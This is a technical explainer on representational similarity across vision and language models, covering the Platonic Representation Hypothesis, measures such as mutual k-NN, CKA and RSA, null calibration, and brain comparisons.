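# Shared representations and mechanisms in models trained on text, images and algorithmic data

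## What it would mean for models trained on different data to share mechanisms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples, which may be text, images, or strings of symbols produced by a simple algorithm. Until about 2020, engineers mostly used transformers for language and convolutional networks for images. Transformers now handle both, and this common design made it natural to ask whether networks trained on different kinds of data, or modalities, learn to represent the world in similar ways, or even to compute in similar ways. People who answer yes can mean quite different things.

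### From a sentence and a photograph to vectors

A language model cuts the sentence "The dog caught the red ball" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its embedding layer is a lookup table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. If each word is one token, the sentence becomes six vectors. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) for images, which have no words to look up. ViT cuts an image into square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector. An image of H by W pixels gives HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a photograph of the same scene, 224 pixels on each side, becomes 14 × 14 = 196 vectors with 16-pixel patches. The model adds a position marker to each vector and puts one extra vector in front, whose final state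 represents the whole image. In ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper, every vector has 768 numbers and the model has 12 layers.

From here on the two models work in much the same way. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: at "ball", the language model takes a weighted mixture of information from the earlier tokens, "red" among them, while in the vision transformer every patch can draw on every other patch. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), treats each position separately. In ViT-Base it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and brings the result back to 768. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer computes

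x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′).

Because each part only adds to the vector at a position, that vector can be pictured as a channel, called the residual stream, that runs the whole depth of the model and that every layer reads from and writes to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of transformers on this picture, which it takes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At the end, a language model multiplies the last vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for each possible next token, and an image classifier produces a score for each class. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that the final layers depend on the task while the core layers stay largely the same across applications.

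Pretraining, a long first phase of training on a large general dataset, sets most of the weights' values. In this phase, a language model learns to predict the next token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their vision transformers to predict the labels of up to 300 million images. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset, often with a new output layer.

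An item's representation at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it at that layer. For the photograph, this can be the extra vector at the front. The sentence has six vectors, which a researcher has to reduce to one, for instance by averaging. A mechanism is an operation the weights perform on such vectors, such as the attention step that brings information about "red" to the position of "ball".

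### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a vision model processes a thousand photographs and a language model processes their captions. The weakest form of sharing one might find is that both models arrange the items alike, for example by placing a dog near a wolf and far from a truck. To check this, a researcher computes the similarity of every pair of items within each model, K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, where f(x) is the representation of x and the brackets stand for the inner product. The researcher then compares the two tables of similarities. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines representational alignment as agreement between two such tables. The two models' vectors can have different numbers of dimensions, because each similarity is computed within a single model.

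A different claim is that a simple map carries one model's representations into the other's: one fixed transformation turns the vision model's vector for each photograph into the language model's vector for its caption. A good fit is stronger evidence when the map has less freedom. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so if one fits exactly, the two models also arrange the items in the same way. A general linear map can change distances and angles. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports a criticism of treating representations as the same whenever an invertible linear map connects them. By that standard, any two full-rank representations count as equivalent if the vectors have more dimensions than there are items. The map should therefore be tested on items that were not used to fit it. Stitching is a more demanding test,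 in which the researcher runs the early layers of one model, applies the map, and feeds the result into the later layers of the other. *Model Stitching* (2023) treats such interchangeability as a strong sign that two representations serve similar purposes, and finds purely geometric scores less informative.

A further claim is that the same internal change has the same effect on output in both models. Stitching already comes close to this claim. To test it, a researcher changes the models' internal states. For example, adding a certain direction to the language model's internal state might make it write "blue" instead of "red". The researcher then checks whether adding the corresponding direction in a model that answers questions about pictures changes its answer in the same way.

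The strongest claim is that the same weights or components perform the computation. Taken literally, this can only be true within one network, or between two networks when one started from the other's weights. For networks trained separately, it has to mean that each contains counterparts of the other's components, connected in the same way to form a circuit.

### A small network in which the claims come apart

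Let a be 1 if a scene contains a dog and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for a ball. A network turns (a, b) into two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, and turns these into one output. Network A copies its inputs into the hidden values and adds them, so it counts the objects. The other three networks are variations on Network A.

| Network | Hidden vectors for dog, ball, both | Output rule | Outputs | Outputs without h₂ |
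|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | h₁ + h₂ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| B (A rotated by 45°) | (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71), (1.41, 0) | 1.41 h₁ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |
| C (A with another output rule) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | h₁ − h₂ | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| D (A stretched) | (10, 0), (0, 1), (10, 1) | 0.1 h₁ + h₂ | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |

The distances between the three scenes are the same in A and B, and a rotation maps one network's hidden vectors exactly onto the other's. The "add a ball" direction, carried over by that rotation, raises the count by one in both networks. Yet B uses only its first hidden unit, so deleting the second changes nothing, while A needs both. Two networks can therefore arrange their representations in the same way but compute the count with different units. Even identical representations can be used differently, since C has the same hidden vectors as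 A, but adding 1 to h₂ raises A's output and lowers C's. Conversely, D counts exactly as A does with a different arrangement, in which the vector for the dog is ten times further from the one for the ball than from the one for both together.

B and D come from a general recipe that Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study in *Not all solutions are created equal*. If a network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂, inserting any invertible matrix Q and its inverse changes the hidden vectors almost arbitrarily but leaves the output the same, since W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁). Real networks have less freedom, because the nonlinear function between layers acts on each unit separately and, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, prevents a free choice of rotation. But much freedom remains. Braun and colleagues took a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until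 the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit did not change for any image in the training set.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce contrived arrangements like the elephant, and Braun and colleagues offer a reason. They prove that in two-layer linear networks, the solutions most robust to random noise in the weights all have the same table of similarities, which the task fixes. Neither robustness to noisy inputs nor good performance on new data limits the table in this way. If training favours something like robust, small weights, networks that compute the same function will tend to arrange their representations similarly, but this is not guaranteed. Exceptions also occur without deliberate tampering. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) recounts an experiment in which recurrent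 networks of different designs solved a task with similar dynamics but different geometry.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity by how well the input can be reconstructed. Its result, that similar representations guarantee similar function, seems to be the opposite of the one above, but it concerns what someone could extract from the vectors. Networks A and C hold the same information but compute different things with it.

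Researchers can disagree about whether two networks share a mechanism even when the networks have only one layer and do simple arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, as a clock face adds hours modulo 12. One network had ordinary learned attention and the other had fixed attention. Both learned to place the numbers on circles. According to the paper, the first network then adds the two angles ("Clock"), whereas the second averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in ("Pizza"). With the circles isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the second network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined trained networks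 from that work. They analysed whole groups of neurons together, found the same disc in both networks, and concluded that both use one algorithm. Whether large models of text and images are judged to share a mechanism will therefore depend a great deal on the level of detail at which they are compared.

### Three kinds of comparison

The cleanest test of convergence compares models trained separately, such as a language model that has never received an image and a vision model that has never received a caption. Any agreement between them cannot come from joint training. Researchers still need matched pairs, such as a photograph and a sentence describing it, to know which items to compare. Because the models have no weights in common, they can at most have separate circuits that correspond to each other. It is also easy to overlook the influence of language on a vision model's training. CLIP,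 a widely used vision model, learned by matching images to captions, and Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models align with language models better than other vision models do. Even ordinary class labels bring human categories into a vision model.

Another approach adapts a text model to images. Huh and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which a single linear projection from a vision model into a language model was enough to produce good captions and answers about pictures. If the language model's weights stay frozen, such a result shows that layers trained on text can use vectors that come from images. It does not show that the text model had learned image-like representations by itself, because the projection was trained to produce vectors the language model can use, and the vision model had already analysed the picture. If the language model's weights also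 change, some of the success may come from new learning, so the result should be compared with that of a model that starts from random weights.

In a model trained on both text and images, researchers can test for shared mechanisms by disabling a component and checking whether performance drops on text, images, or both. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) is one such study of modality-specific mechanisms in vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. A single model may still use different parts of its network for the two modalities. If researchers do find shared circuits, joint training may have produced them, so they are poor evidence that separately trained models would converge. Many systems are hybrids, in which developers join a pretrained vision model to a pretrained language model and then train the combination.

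### Where the idea came from

Early work compared models within one modality. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights, then matched their units by how strongly their activations correlated over the same images. They defined convergent learning as networks arriving at the same features, or at groups of features that span similar spaces. In the first layer, the best-matched units correlated almost perfectly and the worst-matched at about 0.3. Groups of units often covered the same small subspace even where the individual units differed.

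Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, extended the idea from features to circuits. Their universality claim, one of three they labelled speculative, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in several vision networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. They argued that establishing the claim would require showing that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them. Correlation between units in different models would not be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector fire on many of the same images.

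Huh and colleagues extend the idea across modalities with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that images and text are both projections of that reality. They support this with the finding that stronger language models align better with vision models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute the extent of the convergence in *Back into Plato's Cave*, where they find that image and text models share broad categories but not fine structure.

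The claim that procedural data helps vision is more about a model's weights than about how its representations are arranged. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* that a vision transformer learns to classify images better after a short warm-up on sequences from simple algorithms, such as correctly nested brackets, which have no meaning or visual content. They suggest that the warm-up teaches the model generic computations that it can then use on images. A network trained on brackets could learn these without representing a dog or a ball.

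## Measuring whether two models arrange the same things alike

The debate over convergence began with the weakest claim, that separately trained models arrange the same items similarly. Testing it requires many decisions before anything can be computed, and the protocol of Huh and colleagues illustrates these decisions.

They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions from WIT, a public dataset. They ran each image through a vision model and its caption through a language model, and kept the vectors from every layer. At each layer, they represented an image by the vector of the vision transformer's extra class token, and a caption by the average of its token vectors, because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They also cut off extreme values, since a few components of a transformer's vectors can be far larger than the rest, and scaled every vector to length one so that only its direction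 counts.

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 give 384 pairs, so the highest score will be somewhat inflated even if the models share nothing.

### Counting shared neighbours

Their score, mutual k-NN, asks how many of an item's k nearest neighbours the two models have in common. Let Vᵢ be the k images closest to image i in the vision model, and Tᵢ the k captions closest to caption i in the language model. With n pairs,

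mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k.

A score of 1 means that every item has the same k neighbours in both models. As an example with k = 2, suppose there are six captioned photographs, and each model's vectors have length one and two dimensions. Each item is then a point on a circle, and items separated by smaller angles are more similar. The angles in the table are arbitrary.

| Item | Image at | Caption at | Two nearest images | Two nearest captions | Shared |
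|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0° | 60° | wolf, cat | cat, ball | 1 |
| Wolf | 10° | 0° | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 40° | 40° | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Ball | 100° | 90° | car, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Car | 120° | 160° | ball, fire engine | fire engine, ball | 2 |
| Fire engine | 170° | 170° | car, ball | car, ball | 2 |

The models share 10 of a possible 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.83. Two unrelated models would also share some neighbours by chance. Each caption has five possible neighbours, and two of them correspond to the image's nearest neighbours. A neighbour picked at random therefore matches with probability k/(n − 1) = 2/5, so the chance level is 0.4.

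The score doesn't depend on the order of the k neighbours. In the example, the wolf gets full marks although its nearest image is the dog and its nearest caption is the cat. The score also doesn't depend on anything beyond the k neighbours, so it could stay the same if the car and the fire engine moved further from the animals in one model.

Real scores are much lower. Koepke and colleagues repeated the measurement on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions, and the language model OpenLLaMA. They got 0.135 at k = 10, so an image and its caption share on average about 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give a score of 10/1,023, or about a tenth of a neighbour out of ten. The measured score is about 14 times that, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours differ. At k = 1 the score was 0.058, so the nearest neighbour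 is the same in both models for about 59 of the 1,024 items, compared with one by chance.

Koepke and colleagues argue that the multiple of chance is the wrong measure, because two identical representations would agree on the neighbours at every neighbourhood size k. So a score far above chance is good evidence that the models share something, but not that they share nearly everything.

### Comparing all pairs with CKA and RSA

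Two other common scores use every pair of items. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare networks. Put one model's vectors in the rows of a matrix X and the other's in the rows of Y, and subtract the mean from every column. The tables of similarities are then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and

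CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each written out as one long vector. The numerator is, up to a constant, HSIC, a general measure of statistical dependence. Rotating either model's vectors, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along a single direction changes it.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the numerator as Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩², where uᵢ and vⱼ are the main patterns of variation across the items in the two models, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the variance each accounts for. A pattern with a tenth of the variance in both models therefore counts for a hundredth as much. Because of this weighting, deleting low-variance directions hardly affected CKA in an earlier experiment recounted in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022), even when simple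 classifiers trained on the representation became much less accurate.

CKA can also be far too low. Davari and colleagues take two identical sets of vectors and move one item away in one of them. As the distance grows, CKA falls towards

(‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √d / (n − 1),

where x is the item's original vector and d is the effective number of dimensions. For an item of average length, with 1,024 items and d = 50, the limit is about 0.007, although 1,023 of the items have not moved at all. Scaling every vector to length one rules out an outlier this extreme. Davari and colleagues also adjusted trained networks so that CKA came out high or low as they wished, with little change in what the networks did.

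Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presents it as a way to compare a model with a brain recording when nobody knows which unit of the model corresponds to which channel of the recording. RSA does this by comparing tables of the distances between stimuli in each representation. Each table records which distinctions a representation emphasises, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014).

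In the version that Koepke and colleagues use, the distance between two items is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The researcher ranks all m = n(n − 1)/2 distances within each model and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

RSA = 1 − 6 Σ δ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. (This short formula assumes that there are no ties.) The six items in the example form 15 pairs. Dog and ball are the tenth closest pair of images but the third closest pair of captions, so δ = 7, the largest disagreement. The squares add up to 168, and RSA = 1 − 1,008/3,360 = 0.70.

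This form of RSA uses ranks, so it ignores how much larger one distance is than another. It also weights every pair equally. A set of 1,024 items has 523,776 pairs, and at most 2% of them join an item to one of its ten nearest neighbours. The score therefore mostly reflects how the models order pairs of unrelated items.

| Score | Value in the example | Average if the captions are shuffled | Main thing it leaves out |
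|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN (k = 2) | 0.83 | 0.40 | Order within the k neighbours, and everything beyond them |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.28 | Directions with little variance |
| RSA | 0.70 | 0 | The sizes of the distances |

All three numbers come from the same two arrangements, so a score means little without the name of its measure. CKA is high here because both models have one dominant axis that runs from animals to vehicles. The same thing happens with real models. Koepke and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, with long captions. CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its value between two vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three strongest directions in each model, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the others.

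The three measures also have different chance levels, which change with the number of items and the size of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the scores. Even after calibration, none of the measures captures how a network uses its vectors, so networks A and C in the earlier example would score 1 on all three despite their different outputs. Klabunde and colleagues therefore treat representational scores as a partial view that needs to be combined with a comparison of outputs.

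### The experiment behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues applied mutual k-NN with k = 10 to their Wikipedia pairs. The language models came from three open families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, each in several sizes. The vision models were vision transformers, some trained to classify labelled images and others to reconstruct hidden patches. They also included DINOv2 models, CLIP models, and CLIP models trained further on classification.

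The researchers rated each language model by how well it predicted four million tokens of web text. They measured this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of the text using the model's predictions, so a lower number means a better model. Alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly as the language models improved by this measure, and better vision models likewise aligned more with the language models. The CLIP models' high alignment dropped after the further training on classification.

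Language models more closely aligned with DINOv2 also tended to do better on other language tasks. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low until alignment was fairly high and then climbed. Larger models with more training data tend to do better on all these measures at once, so resembling a vision model may not be what makes a language model better at arithmetic.

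The same paper compares 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Huh and colleagues grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks had similar representations, while those that solved few differed from the strong models and from each other. The evidence for this convergence within one modality depends less on the choice of measure, since most of the measures they tried ranked the pairs of vision models similarly.

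The choice of measure matters more across modalities. Huh and colleagues first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of one modality. They switched to comparing nearest neighbours, reasoning that it may not matter exactly how similar two models rate unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also built a hybrid measure that equals CKA when k, the number of neighbours, covers all the items, and the trend grew clearer as k shrank. Their reason for preferring neighbours is sensible, but they switched after seeing the CKA result, and the evidence for cross-modal convergence comes largely from the measure that shows it most clearly.

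The highest cross-modal score in the experiment was about 0.16. Huh and colleagues note that the maximum is 1 and leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference between the models. They also caution that models of images and text may never have the same information to represent, since an image cannot easily convey a belief in free speech and a sentence cannot fully describe a solar eclipse. They add that convergence could have social causes, because researchers tend to build systems that resemble human thinking. Koepke and colleagues later ran the test on 55 language models and found a weaker trend, with alignment leveling off among recent models when models are judged by reasoning benchmarks.

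### Whether the alignment follows meaning

A score of 0.16 could come from something shallow, such as both models grouping outdoor scenes together. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) altered images and captions to test what the alignment depends on. They compared eight pairs of models, each a DINOv2 vision transformer and a BLOOM or OpenLLaMA model, using 1,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO.

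Their main measure is more permissive than the ones above. They fitted a linear map from one model's vectors X to the other's vectors Y by ridge regression, which minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

and so penalises large weights W. They then correlated the predicted with the actual values on items they had held out. A high score means that one model's vectors linearly predict the other's, even if the distances between items differ. The map can run in either direction, and the two directions gave different results.

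Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not lower the scores. Removing the background lowered them in both directions (t = 3.4 from language to vision and 7.3 from vision to language, with p = 0.011 and 0.0002). Removing the foreground objects lowered them more (t = 10.1 and 11.7). These t values measure how consistent a difference is across the eight pairs of models, not how large it is.

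Changing the captions affected alignment only when the map went from vision to language. Keeping just the nouns lowered alignment moderately (t = 3.6), while scrambling the words had by far the most consistent effect (t = 22.8). A scrambled caption still has all its words, so alignment depends on more than which objects are present. But part of the drop may occur because scrambled text is unusual input for a language model.

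He et al. conclude that the shared structure is semantic and robust to changes in appearance. But in their replication with three other families of language models, grey images did reduce alignment (t = 8.1 and 2.7). Captions often mention colours, so colour is partly semantic, which makes it hard to separate content from appearance.

He and colleagues compared alignment with human judgement using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people saw two generated images for the same prompt and chose the one they preferred. The researchers sampled 1,000 of these choices and computed one alignment score for the preferred images and another for the rejected ones. The preferred images aligned better with the prompts in all eight pairs of models (t = 19.8 from language to vision and 10.2 from vision to language, both p < 0.001).

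This comparison of two groups of images does not measure how often the models would have picked the same image as a person for a given prompt. Some people may also have preferred an image because it looked better rather than because it fitted the words. The companion test on captions is even weaker evidence about people, because it uses CLIP scores, which are produced by a model, in place of human ratings. In that test, captions with a high CLIP score aligned better with their images than captions with a low one (t = 3.9 and 17.8).

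Alignment also rose when He and colleagues replaced the vector of one caption with the mean over several captions of the same image, up to about ten captions. Averaging over several images of one caption raised it too, up to about seven images. When they randomly mismatched images and captions, the scores stayed near zero however many they averaged, so the gain depends on correct pairs. Averaging probably removes details specific to one caption or image and leaves what the descriptions have in common. He and colleagues add that these results do not prove a shared mechanism, which would require interventions on the models.

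### Comparisons with the brain

Activity in a patch of cortex can also be written as a vector, so the same methods apply to brains. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used RSA to compare regions across the whole cortex with 37 models. The brain data came from fMRI scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the photographs, and the language models processed captions.

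Vision models matched the brain best in the regions where people's responses were most alike. Language models mainly matched a region towards the side and back of the brain that responds to people, animals and movement, where they did better than vision models. Their scores in early visual cortex were near zero or negative. A language model's alignment in its first layer closely predicted the level it reached later (r = 0.97), which suggests that much of the match comes from the words in the caption rather than from what the model does with them.

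*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies, most of which fit a linear map from a model's vectors to brain activity. Several find that larger models predict brain activity better, which the review treats as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. But when one of the reviewed studies, by Lin and colleagues, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Longer vectors give a linear map more features to fit, whether or not the model has learned anything, so the size trend alone is weak support for the hypothesis.

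Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, compared the eight people's brains with each other. They learned a separate space for each person and found rotations between the spaces without using information about which scans belonged to the same image. On 515 new images, the correct match came first 78% of the time, against 0.2% by chance. The average RSA between people was 0.63. It was no higher than about 0.6 between repeated viewings by the same person, even for the two people whose images the method identified almost perfectly. A middling RSA score is therefore compatible with nearly perfect matching of individual items.

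## Checking a similarity score against chance, model size and sample size

Two models with nothing in common can reach a CKA of 0.5, which is roughly the score for two tables of random numbers, each with 1,024 items in 1,024 dimensions. Mutual k-NN with k = 10 would give the same tables a score of about 0.01. A raw score therefore means little without a comparison. Since 2024, researchers have tried comparisons using shuffled captions, untrained networks, much larger collections of images, and pairs of models from one modality, each of which can reveal a different error.

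### Why wide and deep models score higher

Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other. Each item then resembles only itself, so a model's table of similarities has large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Any two such tables look alike, which raises their CKA. If all directions have equal variance, two unrelated models with d dimensions, compared on n items, get a CKA of about d/(n + d). Real models have a lower baseline because a few directions hold much of their variance, but it still rises with width. Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the problem also affects models that do share something. In their example, with the number of items fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the models get wider, whatever the true value is.

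Mutual k-NN has a chance level of k/(n − 1), where the researcher chooses k. This level doesn't depend on the width d, which the model's architecture determines.

Depth adds another error, because researchers pick the best score from all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. With M pairs, Gröger and colleagues bound the expected maximum chance score by μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ and σ describe the chance scores of single pairs and C is a constant. The bound grows slowly with M: going from 384 pairs to 3,200 raises the second term by about a sixth.

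Better language models tend to be wider and deeper, so both errors grow with model quality, the same variable along which Huh and colleagues looked for convergence.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both errors with one procedure, which they call null calibration:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer belong together. Use the same shuffle in every layer, search all pairs of layers again, and keep the highest score.
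3. Repeat step 2, for instance 200 times. Sort the shuffled scores together with T, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

A CKA of 0.60 is rescaled to 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, and to 0.43 if the threshold is 0.30. Shuffling changes only which caption is paired with which image. Each model keeps its width, depth and arrangement of the items, so the shuffled scores are inflated as much as the real one. The procedure assumes that the items are interchangeable. If a collection contains groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to account for them.

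The researchers then repeated the Wikipedia experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language models' ranking by capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, corrected for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
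| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely two sets of vectors match after the best rotation. Its values come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

The growth in CKA scores with capability mostly vanished. All 204 pairs still scored above chance (p < 0.05) on both CKA and mutual k-NN, so the models do share some of their overall arrangement, but better language models don't clearly share more of it. The mutual k-NN scores kept their trend partly because they had little inflation to begin with. Their chance level was about 0.01, while real scores reached 0.16.

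Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other. They found the same pattern between language models and the VideoMAE family of video models, although only the two largest video models showed a clear trend.

### Neighbours without distances

The Aristotelian hypothesis leaves out how near the neighbours are. The evidence for leaving this out comes from a version of CKA that counts only very close items as similar, which gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near zero. This test is weak because, at its narrowest setting, almost every item resembles only itself, which leaves little to compare. For example, two unit vectors 0.5 apart have a similarity of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004.

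*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests distances more directly. It also argues that comparing mutual k-NN with CKA can't separate the effect of locality from the effect of distances, because mutual k-NN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them.

Their global measure that ignores distances uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. A tree over n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. In the earlier example with six captioned photographs, the tree for the images has the links dog–wolf, wolf–cat, cat–ball, ball–car and car–fire engine. The tree for the captions has wolf–cat, cat–dog, dog–ball, ball–car and car–fire engine. Three of the five links match, so the score is 0.6. The score expected by chance is 2/n,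 or 0.33 for six items.

To bring distances in, You and colleagues multiply each shared link by

w = exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. At τ = 1, a 10% difference in length keeps 91% of the link's weight. At τ = 0.01 it keeps less than 0.01%.

After calibration, alignment generally rose with model capability for both neighbours and tree links. As the researchers demanded closer agreement on distances, alignment fell and the trend flattened at both scales. They conclude that models converge much more on which items are linked, locally and globally, than on distances. The fall is unsurprising, given how harsh the weights become. The tree is also only partly a global measure, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make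 up at least half of the tree, so a good score on the tree is partly a good score on neighbours.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling captions tests whether two models are more similar than chance, but not whether training made them similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 trained language models with untrained counterparts that had random weights, giving them all the same 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones.

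These are raw CKA values from models with many dimensions and only 800 items, so width probably inflates the 0.864 somewhat. But width cannot explain why untrained models shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours and trained ones 44%, when chance would give less than 1%. A likely reason is that a random network still preserves differences in its input. Two problems with many words in common can get similar vectors without any learning, and this happens in every network that processes the same text.

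Usama and Chang infer that language models start out similar, that training makes them less so, and that much of their similarity comes from architecture. Their study includes no vision models, and its result doesn't apply directly to images and captions. An untrained vision model receives pixels and an untrained language model receives words, so their representations can't be similar simply because both models pass on the same input.

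The average of 0.612 also combines layers with very different scores. For each model, the researchers found the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), but the reverse was true for mathematics.

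A classifier trained on one model's vectors predicted whether another model would answer correctly with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the directions that carried this information, only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers changed, depending on how they chose the problems. Models can therefore contain the same information without using it to answer, as networks A and C did in the small example.

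### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection searched for neighbours. They first used a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs of web images and captions from LAION. Between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, mutual k-NN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1.

The score expected by chance fell much faster than the cross-modal score. With 15 million items, chance is about 0.0000007, so the cross-modal score rose from 14 times chance to about 12,000 times. Finding the same ten items among millions is a harder test, though, and could by itself explain a lower score. Same-modality pairs serve as a control for this. Their scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the gallery grew, falling by at most half, while the cross-modal score at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. Two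 sizes of OpenLLaMA, or of DINOv2, are an easy comparison because their training is similar. DINOv2 and CLIP are trained less similarly, and their score also fell far less than the cross-modal scores.

Koepke and colleagues explain the difference with photographs of cars. In a small gallery, the nearest image and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. In a large one, the nearest image shows a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption names the same model of car, so the two matches are different items even though both are good.

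The score hardly changes if k grows with the gallery at k = n/100, from 10 neighbours out of about 1,000 to 150,000 out of 15 million. In both cases the score measures overlap among the nearest 1% of items, and a small random sample gives about the same estimate of that overlap as a large one, only with more noise. Keeping k at 10 instead shrinks the region from the nearest 1% to less than a millionth of the gallery. The two curves therefore measure overlap at different scales, and the original test, with 10 neighbours out of 1,024, measured it for the nearest 1%.

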